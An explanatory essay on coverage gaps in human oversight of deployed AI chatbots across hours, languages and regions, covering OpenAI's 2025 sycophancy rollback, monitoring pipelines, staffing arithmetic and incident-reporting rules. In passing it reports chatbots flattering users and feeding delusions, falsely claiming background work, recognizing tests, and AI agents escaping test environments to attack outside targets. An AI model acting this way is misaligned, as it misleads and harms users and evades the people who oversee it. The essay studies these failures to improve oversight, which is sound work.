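# Coverage gaps in human oversight of deployed AI across hours, languages and regions

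## How an AI company learns that something has gone wrong

Companies test AI products before release, but some failures still get through. A chatbot may encourage a delusion, confidently state a falsehood or help a scammer write to victims. Reactive oversight is the work of finding and correcting such failures after they occur in use. It backs up other defenses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, places monitoring alongside model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a sealed-off environment) and safeguards that block dangerous requests. Reactive oversight deals with incidents, which are events or patterns in which a deployed AI product causes harm or could plausibly cause it. An incident can be one terrible answer or a slight change of tone that reaches hundreds of millions of people.

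A company may have a record of every conversation and still not know about a problem until it receives a signal, such as an automated flag, a user's report, a press story or a call from an authority. Signals usually arrive faster than staff can read them, so a program or a person has to triage them, which means sorting them by urgency to decide which ones staff read first. A person then reads the evidence and judges whether the problem is real and how bad it is. Finally, someone with the power to act changes the product, closes an account or calls the police. An incident can stall at any of these steps.

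### One failure, from release to rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, recognized that it was faulty and began withdrawing it, all in under a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Complaints started right away, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the fault was clear to them. Late that night they changed the system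 prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Time to detect is the time from the start of an incident to the first signal that someone recognizes as a sign of trouble. Here it was three days at most. Time to respond is the time from that recognition to an action that stops or limits the harm. Here it was less than a day for the stopgap and roughly two days for the rollback. It helps to separate the two because better searching shortens time to detect, while time to respond depends on whether anyone with the authority to change the product is working on a Sunday night.

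Neither time is as exact as it looks. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, so the company arguably had its first signal before the incident began. The late March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates shared the fault. The rollback ended the worst of the problem but left a milder form of it in place for hundreds of millions of users.

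Another measure, coverage, is the share of failures that occur when and where someone is available who can understand and act on them. Suppose a company's reviewers work 40 of the week's 168 hours and read the languages of half its users. If failures were spread evenly across hours and users, coverage would be about 12%. The company might still learn of the other 88%, but later or from someone outside it.

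### Where signals come from

An AI company learns of problems fastest from classifiers, which are models that score text, images or behavior for signs of a given problem. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. For child sexual abuse material, it also describes using a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Classifiers work at any hour and tend to be the first to catch familiar problems. But they miss some real cases, flag some harmless ones, and are little use against kinds of failure they haven't been set up to detect.

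Users first report problems that annoy or harm them, such as an answer they know is wrong, a lost file or an absurd compliment. They are much less likely to report behavior they enjoy or false claims they believe.

Some failures are found only when someone reads ordinary conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticize the replies so that later ones improve. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first. This protects privacy, but it also makes the contractors poorly placed to spot a particular person in trouble.

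AI models now do some of this reading too. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models review past conversations, look for places where the user's mood worsened, and assess whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake was arguing with a chatbot that kept denying there had been one nearby. In another, the chatbot said it would work in the background, then said hours later that it could not. Users appeared not to have noticed some of the faults. The method works across several languages and needs no list of failures to look for, which is an advantage over a classifier. But it runs on old conversations, and only where users'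 settings let OpenAI use them to improve its models, so it is better suited to finding patterns than to catching an emergency in progress.

Journalists and outside researchers usually report problems later, but in more detail. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to the hospital and three died. In a study posted online in March 2025, a team from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may chat more, but it was evidence of a possible problem. The safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions.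 Some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the suggestion was neglected for months.

Authorities are usually the last to step in, after harm has become a complaint, a crime or a breach of law, but they can force a company to act. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority responded in 2023 after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. The authority immediately restricted the processing of Italians' data and gave OpenAI 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring, after fixing several of the violations.

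### How OpenAI describes its own monitoring

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026), which is mainly about violence, gives the fullest public description of such a chain at the company. The chain starts with automated detection. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) check what users write and how they behave.

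Trained staff then assess each flagged account or conversation. They consider the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time, because a phrase that looks worrying alone may come from a thriller the user is writing. They can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a breach of policy or send it up for closer review. If a breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and the user can appeal.

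Only a limited number of cases go on to an in-depth investigation, where staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. The company keeps these criteria flexible because someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot the target, means and date.

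The design is sensible, but it is hard to tell how well it runs because OpenAI did not say how many reviewers it has, what hours they work, which languages they cover or how long they take to decide on a flagged conversation. OpenAI's earlier *Helping people when they need it most* describes "a small team" that reviews conversations about harming others and can ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of messages to review and cannot keep up.

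OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is more than two a day, from a product with more than 900 million users. Without knowing how many conversations the systems flagged and how many a person read, outsiders can't tell whether the referrals cover most of the dangerous cases or a small fraction of them.

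The design is also meant to find users who break the rules, but in the sycophancy episode the fault was in the product and the users had broken no rules.

### Finding only what one looks for

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so one of the first signs that ChatGPT was drawing some people into delusions came by email. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling messages from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human had, and who believed it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. A system that counted complaints would have recorded these messages as positive feedback or missed them entirely. Altman forwarded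 them to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it.

After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a statistical sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. On the same base of 800 million weekly users, the second figure comes to 1.2 million. Any population of that size includes many people with psychosis, and the sample does not separate out those whom the chatbot made worse, so these are not counts of people ChatGPT harmed. They do show that ChatGPT had a large group of vulnerable users months after those emails, and that OpenAI had to search deliberately to estimate the group's size.

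Companies also need investigators to find the kinds of problems they are already looking for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-written social media posts led to a much larger operation. It was built around a self-described expert community based in Israel, with copied academic work on its website and operators who hid their Russian origins. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people, but OpenAI still found it because it had staff whose job was to follow such leads.

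An empty incident log is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that little went wrong, or that nobody searched.

### Three older trades

Other industries have been watching for trouble around the clock for much longer, and AI companies can borrow from them, up to a point.

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a social platform break its rules and removing them. Classifiers send posts to review queues, and people decide the cases the classifiers cannot, much as in OpenAI's chain. Reviewing chatbot conversations requires the same language skills, since a moderator who cannot read Amharic cannot judge a threat in Amharic. But anyone who sees a public post can report it, while a chat is private, and its only human reader may be the person in danger or the person planning the harm. Deleting a post also protects everyone who has not seen it yet, whereas a chatbot's answer has usually reached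 its whole audience before anyone reviews it.

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Junior analysts typically sort the alerts and pass the serious ones to senior colleagues. Many centers run day and night, either in shifts or by "follow-the-sun", where offices in different time zones hand over to one another so that each works by day. AI companies can adopt the same tiers of analysts and shift schedules, and can likewise measure how long detection and response take. These practices suit misuse by organized groups especially well. They suit harmful conversations less well, because reviewers have to understand a conversation to judge it, whereas a suspicious login looks much the same across countries.

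On-call work keeps software running at night. A named engineer, away from work, must answer an urgent alert within a set time, and often starts by undoing the latest change. This is especially useful in AI because one update changes a chatbot's behavior for everyone at once, so one rollback can repair it for everyone, which no moderator can do. But the alerts depend on measurements that cross a set threshold, such as a jump in errors or a page that stops loading, and a chatbot that flatters its users still loads normally. When OpenAI released an overly flattering model in April 2025, an alarm based on its test results would not have gone off, because most of the scores looked good and users in the small trial liked the model.

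### How companies react, as far as the press can tell

It is harder to establish what companies generally do once they know of a problem than what one company did over one weekend. Popchanovska and colleagues made the broadest attempt, using three public collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. They took 9,705 entries, each represented by a single news article, and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every action the article reported as a response. The model found no such action, or no AI incident, in 2,803 entries. It then sorted 6,893 of the rest into 32 types of response, with up to five types per entry.

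Investigation was the most common type of response in all three collections, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified entries. Actions by courts, police, regulators and governments appeared in 34% to 45%. Steps that restricted or withdrew a system, or limited where people could use it, appeared in 20% to 25%. Payments or market restrictions appeared in 13% to 16%, and outright denial or avoidance in 3% to 4%.

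The data cannot show that companies prefer inquiries to repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues stress that engineering fixes and changes to monitoring mostly stay inside the company, while lawsuits and fines make news. Newspapers would not normally report a change to a system prompt late on a Sunday night, for example. Denial is probably undercounted too, since the press rarely covers a company's silence. The entries also mix what companies did with what others did to them, the same incident can appear in more than one collection, and an announced measure counts whether or not anyone carried it out.

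The sorting was fairly reliable. Two people independently labeled 300 entries, and the researchers measured agreement between each pair of raters by dividing the number of labels both had used by the number either had used. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. In a separate check of 100 articles, a second AI model judged 87% of the extracted statements faithful to the source. Most of the faulty statements had dropped a hedge or an attribution, and the errors were concentrated in articles that were not in English.

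## Four views on how to close the gaps

Suppose a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice in Tamil at 3 a.m. on a Sunday in California, when it is afternoon in Chennai. Some people would say the company should have had a Tamil speaker on duty. Others would have software flag the conversations and pass the worst of them to a person. Some critics would ask why the company released a model with that fault, and others would ask why no law required the company to look for it.

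These approaches compete for the same money and attention more than they contradict one another. Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could measure, and in some cases already have.

### People on duty at every hour and in every language

The same sentence can be a threat, a joke or a song lyric, and it may take someone who grew up with the dialect to tell which. *Content Moderation in the Global South*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, supports this argument with evidence from social media. The center spent 18 months studying four low-resource languages, which have little digitized text for training and testing models: Tamil, Kiswahili, Quechua and the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb. Its researchers interviewed users, moderators, activists and company representatives, and surveyed more than 560 frequent social media users.

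They found that companies often ask moderators from one country to cover a whole region. Moderators generally have to review dialects other than their own, and they make many errors as a result. Some receive English-language posts from all over the world because they know basic English, even if they know nothing about the places the posts come from. So a company can count Arabic as covered when nobody on duty reliably understands a post from Algiers.

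The center saw more promise in JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that assigns moderators to content in their native language. Its users seem largely satisfied, though the center left open whether the approach would work on a much larger platform.

People also notice gaps in oversight. Some Quechua speakers told the researchers that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua posts often went unmoderated. These users were mostly trying to avoid moderation they thought unfair, but a scammer could use the same gap.

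The argument for overnight monitoring is simpler. Night at a company's headquarters is daytime for many of its users, and people in distress may well write at night wherever they live. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the need for it in May 2025, after someone changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Teslarati's *xAI tackles Grok’s unsolicited responses after unauthorized change* quotes its promise of a "24/7 monitoring team" for faulty answers that automated systems missed, "so we can respond faster if all other measures fail."

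Round-the-clock staffing in many languages would cost less than it may seem. Filling one seat for the whole week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. One seat in each of 50 languages would therefore take around 250 people, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could probably afford. But one person on duty per language can do little more than answer alarms raised by software or other people. Searching ordinary conversations for problems would take far more people.

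Filling a position also doesn't guarantee good judgment. The center found that moderators for languages other than English are often overworked and underpaid, and that they look at disturbing material for long hours with few breaks and little psychological support. A night shift under those conditions would be less effective than one would expect from its headcount.

### Software looks first, people judge what it selects

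Suppose that 900 million people each have one conversation a week with a chatbot, and that a reviewer can judge one conversation a minute. Reading every conversation would take 375,000 full-time reviewers. Many people chat far more than once a week, and many conversations take longer than a minute to read.

This is the main reason that AI companies, like large social platforms, use software for the first check. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) consider manual detection infeasible at such a scale. They describe how AI providers instead run fast classifiers in real time, then use slower ones with more computing power to re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Providers also use other programs to periodically search the accumulated logs for kinds of failure that the fast classifiers may not be able to detect.

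Besides handling volume, classifiers run at any hour and can take in more of the record. In its April 2026 statement on violence, OpenAI noted that a message may look harmless until someone reads it alongside the rest of a long conversation, or alongside several conversations. A moderator who saw only that message would let it through. Software also protects privacy to some extent, because people never read most conversations.

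People still decide the cases in which a mistake would do serious harm. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, and in rare cases OpenAI may alert them by email, text message or push notification that the teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI says it does this when both its system and trained reviewers have detected signs of distress. Human review is a sensible precaution, since a false alarm could do real damage in some families. But the alert can't go out until a reviewer has checked the case, so a company that relies on software still has to consider when its reviewers are working.

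The weakness of this approach is that people can judge only what the software selects. If a classifier misses a threat in Tamil, the Tamil speaker on the review team never sees it. Making the classifier more sensitive helps but also sends reviewers more false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues expect the balance between missed threats and false alarms to get harder to keep as AI systems and their monitors grow.

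They also cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could be higher for harmful conversations, because many cloud faults are presumably technical, and a monitor should detect those more easily than a chatbot that feeds a delusion. It could also be lower, because businesses complain quickly when a service they pay for breaks, while someone with a delusion may not complain at all. Either way, automation left a large gap in an industry with strong reasons to automate. Sidhu and colleagues add that when harm is spread thinly over many people, the provider may be able to detect it only through reports from those people.

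### Preventing failures instead of reacting to them

Even when a company reacts quickly, someone has usually already been exposed to the failure. David Robinson makes a forceful version of this objection in his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken," which *The Atlantic* published on October 3, 2026. During his three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

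Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) explains as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He granted that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error." But a company that works this way is bound to fail sometimes, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his view that the stakes of those failures grow as the technology becomes more capable. He pointed to incidents during the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside targets.

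Robinson wants AI companies to work more like airlines or nuclear plants, with careful planning and several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes his view that human error is "occasional and inevitable." He does not think AI companies have this expertise yet. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

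A sensational Chinese retelling of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut the model down. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If the account is right, OpenAI's detection worked and the delay was in the response.

Robinson was writing mainly about models that might one day escape human control, so his argument needs adjusting to fit a consumer chatbot. OpenAI was able to withdraw its overly flattering model of April 2025 in a day or so, and most users probably came to no lasting harm. Trial and error is a reasonable way to deal with mistakes that a company can undo. But a rollback doesn't help someone who has already stopped taking their medication because a chatbot encouraged it. A fully staffed night shift would have helped that person only if it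 had stepped in before they acted.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," according to The Express Tribune. Constantin reports that OpenAI is also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

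By March 2025, OpenAI had set out a fuller defense of iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It starts from the premise that nobody can predict every problem from theory, so the company has to test its systems in the real world. In 2019, OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It later attributed that degree of caution to a mistaken expectation that AI would one day leap from toy problems to changing the world, and that everything before the leap was practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the passage in which OpenAI says it now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system."

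A case from July 2026 partly supports OpenAI's view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks and given to some of its own staff, who ran into new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment."

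Robinson could cite the same case. The tests missed the failures, and the damage stayed small partly because few people had access. That is the idea behind staged release, in which a company gives a change to a small group first and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. It is a compromise between the two positions, since the company still learns from use while exposing fewer people.

Other critics object to where OpenAI puts the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the 2025 post nudges the company toward releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, went further in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, arguing that if there is a decent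 chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. This argument is strong when applied to superintelligence but much weaker against releasing a slightly better customer-service bot.

How much prevention can achieve also depends on how good the tests are. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests before release are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, the situations are not typical, and models can generally recognize them as tests. They propose taking recent conversations, replacing the old model's replies with replies from the new model, and searching the results for faults.

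OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports encouraging results across about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behavior. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 messages, the team might have predicted 15, or about 7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold. The team registered its predictions in advance only for GPT-5.4 Thinking and made the others in hindsight. The simulated conversations were also realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests it saw.

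However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each of 900 million users sent one message a week, a fault at that rate would still occur 4,500 times a week. The limit also makes faults in less widely used languages harder to measure. If a language accounts for one in every 1,000 messages, a fault in one of every 200 replies in that language would be serious for the people who use it, but it would come to one in 200,000 across the whole product, which is at the limit of what the method can measure. A company could correct for this by sampling more conversations in that language, if it thought to do so and had a person or program able to judge the replies.

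### Duties that come from outside

Supporters of outside rules argue that companies will spend too little where coverage is worst, and that only a legal duty will change this. A company pays the whole cost of a reviewer who reads Quechua, while Quechua speakers bear most of the harm of not having one. If those users bring in little revenue and reporters at the big English-language papers rarely hear from them, the company has little reason to hire the reviewer.

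The same argument is made about pollution and workplace safety. It is harder to show that AI companies behave this way, because they publish little about how they staff their safety work. The Center for Democracy & Technology had the same problem studying social media companies, which keep moderation largely closed to outsiders. It found that most people in the field are discouraged from taking part in outside research. This secrecy is a reason to require companies to publish staffing figures. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to publish how many moderation staff they have for each language.

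Another kind of duty is to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed existing rules and voluntary frameworks and found that these define, classify, monitor and report incidents inconsistently. They regard the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap, and propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template to fill it. They also point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. AI has no widely used equivalent, and people who want AI companies to learn from aviation should probably support creating one.

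The definitions affect what a company must disclose. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while California's also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a failure that recurs, or one that harms many people through a single model, counts as one incident or many. If it counts as one, a chatbot company could use a single entry to report a fault that affected half its users.

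A company can report only the incidents it has noticed, so a reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident gives it no reason to look harder and may give it a reason to avoid looking. A published table of reviewers by language doesn't have this weakness, because it shows which languages have no reviewers whether or not anyone has noticed a failure in them. But the table can't show whether the reviewers are any good or whether they work on Sundays.

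### Where the views are compatible

xAI's promises of May 2025 drew on all four views at once. Automated systems would look first, and people on duty around the clock would deal with what the systems missed. Stricter review of changes to the code would help prevent a repeat, and xAI would publish Grok's instructions so that outsiders could examine them. Nothing in that package is inconsistent, although publishing instructions voluntarily is much weaker than a legal duty.

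The people who ask for more native speakers are also open to software. The Center for Democracy & Technology found researchers in the countries it studied who had built datasets for local dialects and published tools for moderating content in them. Many felt that technology companies ignored their work. Used well, such tools could improve classifiers in the languages where reviewers are scarcest.

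Prevention depends on what companies learn after release. Williams and colleagues' simulation needs real conversations to replay, and OpenAI based its new tests for long-running models on failures its own staff had encountered. The industries Robinson prefers also monitor constantly. Nuclear plants, for example, staff their control rooms day and night even though they work hard to prevent accidents. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson also concluded that the push for safety can come only from outside the companies.

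A company could therefore have software read everything, keep a small staff on duty in many languages to judge what the software flags, turn each failure into a test for the next model, and publish enough for outsiders to check. The four views conflict mainly over what to do first, especially when it affects release dates. Better staffing, better software and reporting duties all allow a company to launch a model and watch it closely, while strict prevention may require it to delay the launch, which can cost far more than employing 250 reviewers.

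### The facts in dispute

Which approach deserves the next dollar, or the next month's delay, depends largely on six questions.

1. How much worse are unstaffed hours? If on-call engineers fix a fault on Sunday night almost as fast as they would on Tuesday afternoon, a full night shift adds little. If incidents wait until Monday, it could be one of the cheapest improvements available.
2. How many affected people tell the company? This share is the reporting rate. At a high rate, a company can learn a lot just by reading its mail promptly. At a rate of one in a hundred, it has to search for failures itself.
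3. Does software work equally well across languages? Letting software look first is a much better plan if a classifier finds threats in Tamil as reliably as in English. If it does not, the languages with the fewest reviewers also have the weakest software, and the two gaps compound.
4. Does faster detection lead to faster action? A company gains little from learning of a problem an hour sooner if the alert then sits for two and a half hours, or if nobody on duty may change the product.
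5. How much can a company catch before release? The more failures tests can find, the stronger the case for delaying a launch until they have found them. Rare failures, and those that appear only when people start using a model in new ways, will still need someone to react.
6. Do rules change staffing? A company that must publish its number of Quechua reviewers might hire some. It might also publish a zero every year and carry on, or hire a few people whose main job is to fill in the reports.

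## Nights, weekends and holidays

An office open for 40 of the week's 168 hours covers 24% of them. If failures start at random times, about three in four start when nobody is at work. Many of those can safely wait until morning, but those that start early in a weekend or holiday wait much longer.

Suppose that staff work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. The week then contains four closed nights of 16 hours and one closed weekend of 64. An incident that starts during a closed stretch waits, on average, for half the length of that stretch, and longer stretches also catch more incidents. If incidents during office hours count as no wait at all, the average wait for a reader is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the length of the week:

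(4 × 16² + 64²) ÷ (2 × 168) = 5,120 ÷ 336 ≈ 15.2 hours

An incident that starts just after 5 p.m. on Friday waits the full 64 hours. If Monday is a public holiday, it waits 88.

The weekend makes up half of the closed hours but causes 80% of the waiting, because squaring the gaps gives the longest one so much weight. Weekend cover is therefore a much better buy than evening cover:

| Schedule | Staffed hours a week | Share of the week covered | Average wait | Longest wait |
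|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 9 to 5 | 40 | 24% | 15.2 hours | 64 hours |
| The same, plus a brief check at noon on Saturday and Sunday | just over 40 | 24% | 7.1 hours | 24 hours |
| Weekdays, 9 a.m. to 1 a.m. | 80 | 48% | 10.1 hours | 56 hours |
| Every day, 9 to 5 | 56 | 33% | 5.3 hours | 16 hours |
| Three offices eight time zones apart, each 9 to 5 on weekdays | 120 | 71% | 6.9 hours | 48 hours |
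| Every hour | 168 | 100% | none | none |

Two short checks cut the average wait by more than half, as long as the person checking can clear the backlog. Doubling the hours covered every weekday reduces the wait by less.

When a user describes an attack planned for tonight, the chance that a reviewer is already at a desk matters more than the average wait, because a reviewer who arrives in five hours may be no more use than one who arrives in 15. By that measure, the three offices do far better than the single office that opens every day. The average wait is a better guide to faults that harm many people slowly, such as a chatbot that has become too flattering.

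Many failures begin with a change somebody made, and people mostly make changes at work, so failures also don't start entirely at random. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached the last of its users on a Friday, so its first two days of full use fell on a weekend. A company that closed its office for the weekend would have lost two days of oversight, which it could have avoided at no expense by releasing on a Tuesday.

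The calculation also assumes that a classifier flags the failure or a user complains. Otherwise, reviewers could work every night for a month without learning of it.

### Night shifts, on-call and follow-the-sun

Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, or 5.3 if a fifth of their paid time goes to leave, sickness and training. On-call work covers the same hours for much less.

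Google's *Being On-Call* sets out the rules for the engineers who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. A primary and a secondary engineer are typically on call at once, and nobody should be on call more than a quarter of the time. With week-long turns, one office needs at least eight engineers, who do other work the rest of the time. Staffing two desks day and night would take ten or eleven people who did nothing else.

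On-call engineers also respond quickly. Google usually gives them five minutes to respond for a service that the public uses directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. These limits depend on how much downtime the company will accept. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, so an engineer who took 20 minutes to reach a laptop during an outage would miss the target. Someone at a desk might respond a few minutes sooner, a small gain compared with an average wait of 15 hours.

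On-call engineers can't handle much volume. Google finds that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, making the repair and writing a review afterward. It therefore allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift and wants most shifts to have none. That limit works for faulty updates, which might happen a few times a year, but not for several hundred flagged conversations a night that somebody has to read and judge. An AI company probably needs both engineers on call to fix the product and reviewers on shift to handle flagged conversations.

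Fatigue is a problem for both groups. Google cites research showing that night shifts damage people's health. It also warns that stress makes on-call engineers fall back on habit. If an outside system caused the last three alerts, an engineer will be tempted to blame it for the fourth without checking. Similarly, a reviewer who has just dismissed three violent song lyrics at 4 a.m. could dismiss a real threat. Google addresses these problems with clear procedures, colleagues who can take over hard cases, and reviews that don't assign blame.

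Too little work can be harmful as well. Engineers who rarely deal with live problems become underconfident or overconfident, and discover what they don't know only during an emergency. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter and runs drills to keep them in practice. Drills could matter even more for someone who monitors a chatbot for rare disasters and may go months without seeing one.

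Follow-the-sun rotations avoid night work. The practitioner's guide *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation* recommends a split between Europe and California, which its author has seen work well. The European office covers 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time, and California then covers 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. local time. The handover shifts by an hour for a few weeks each year because Europe and America change their clocks on different dates. Google considers six engineers in each of two offices a reasonable minimum, so the total rises from eight to 12. The offices also have to spend time coordinating.

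This arrangement is attractive for a company that already has offices on both continents, but it helps only with weeknights. Saturday begins in Dublin and San Francisco within hours of each other, so a company that passes work between weekday offices still has a gap of about two days unless someone works the weekend. This is why the three offices in the table have a longer average wait than one office that opens every day, despite having more than twice the staffed hours.

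### Attackers who choose their hour

Security teams have closely studied when attacks happen, because attackers can plan around a defender's working week. Much of this research concerns ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) surveyed organizations in ten countries. The sample was 1,500 IT and security professionals, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*. Of those who reported an attack, 52% said it came on a weekend or holiday. Among organizations with a security operations center, 78% cut its staff by half or more at those times, and 6% left it empty. The most common reason was work-life balance, cited by 62%, while 47% said the organization was closed and 29% had not expected an attack.

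Weekends and public holidays make up about 31% of the year, so 52% is well above chance. An attack was roughly 2.4 times as likely on a day off as on a working day.

Semperis sells software that protects login systems, so it benefits if customers worry about attacks. Its respondents were answering from memory, and people may remember an attack at Christmas better than one on an ordinary weekday. The share varied widely, from 36% in the energy industry, not far above chance, to 60% in IT and telecoms. The proportion of SOCs run in-house rose by 28 percentage points in a single year, which makes comparisons between editions unsafe, since Semperis may have reached a different mix of organizations. The company's press release muddled the main result by giving the 52% as a share of all organizations surveyed, including those that had not been attacked.

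Investigators' case files are better evidence because they rely on computer logs. Sophos (2026), which sells round-the-clock monitoring, analyzed 661 cases from 70 countries and found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Since 76% of the week falls outside a 40-hour schedule, most attacks would come out of hours even if their timing were random. Hour for hour, a launch was about 2.3 times as likely when the office was closed. For data theft, the out-of-hours share was 79%, barely above the 76% expected by chance.

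Mandiant, Google's security firm, found that 76% of the ransomware launches in its 2023 cases came outside work hours, according to Google Cloud. Launches at random times would produce the same share, but most came in the early morning, which suggests that attackers choose their hour. TechTarget gives a Sophos figure of 91% for the same year. Mandiant and Sophos have different clients and may define business hours differently, so neither figure deserves much weight on its own.

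The evidence that attackers favor certain days is weaker. Axios' *Staying on alert for after-hours cyberattacks* (2023) cites a Sophos finding that 43% of attacks in the first half of 2023 were launched on a Friday or Saturday, compared with the 29% expected by chance. But SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant saw less preference for particular days that year.

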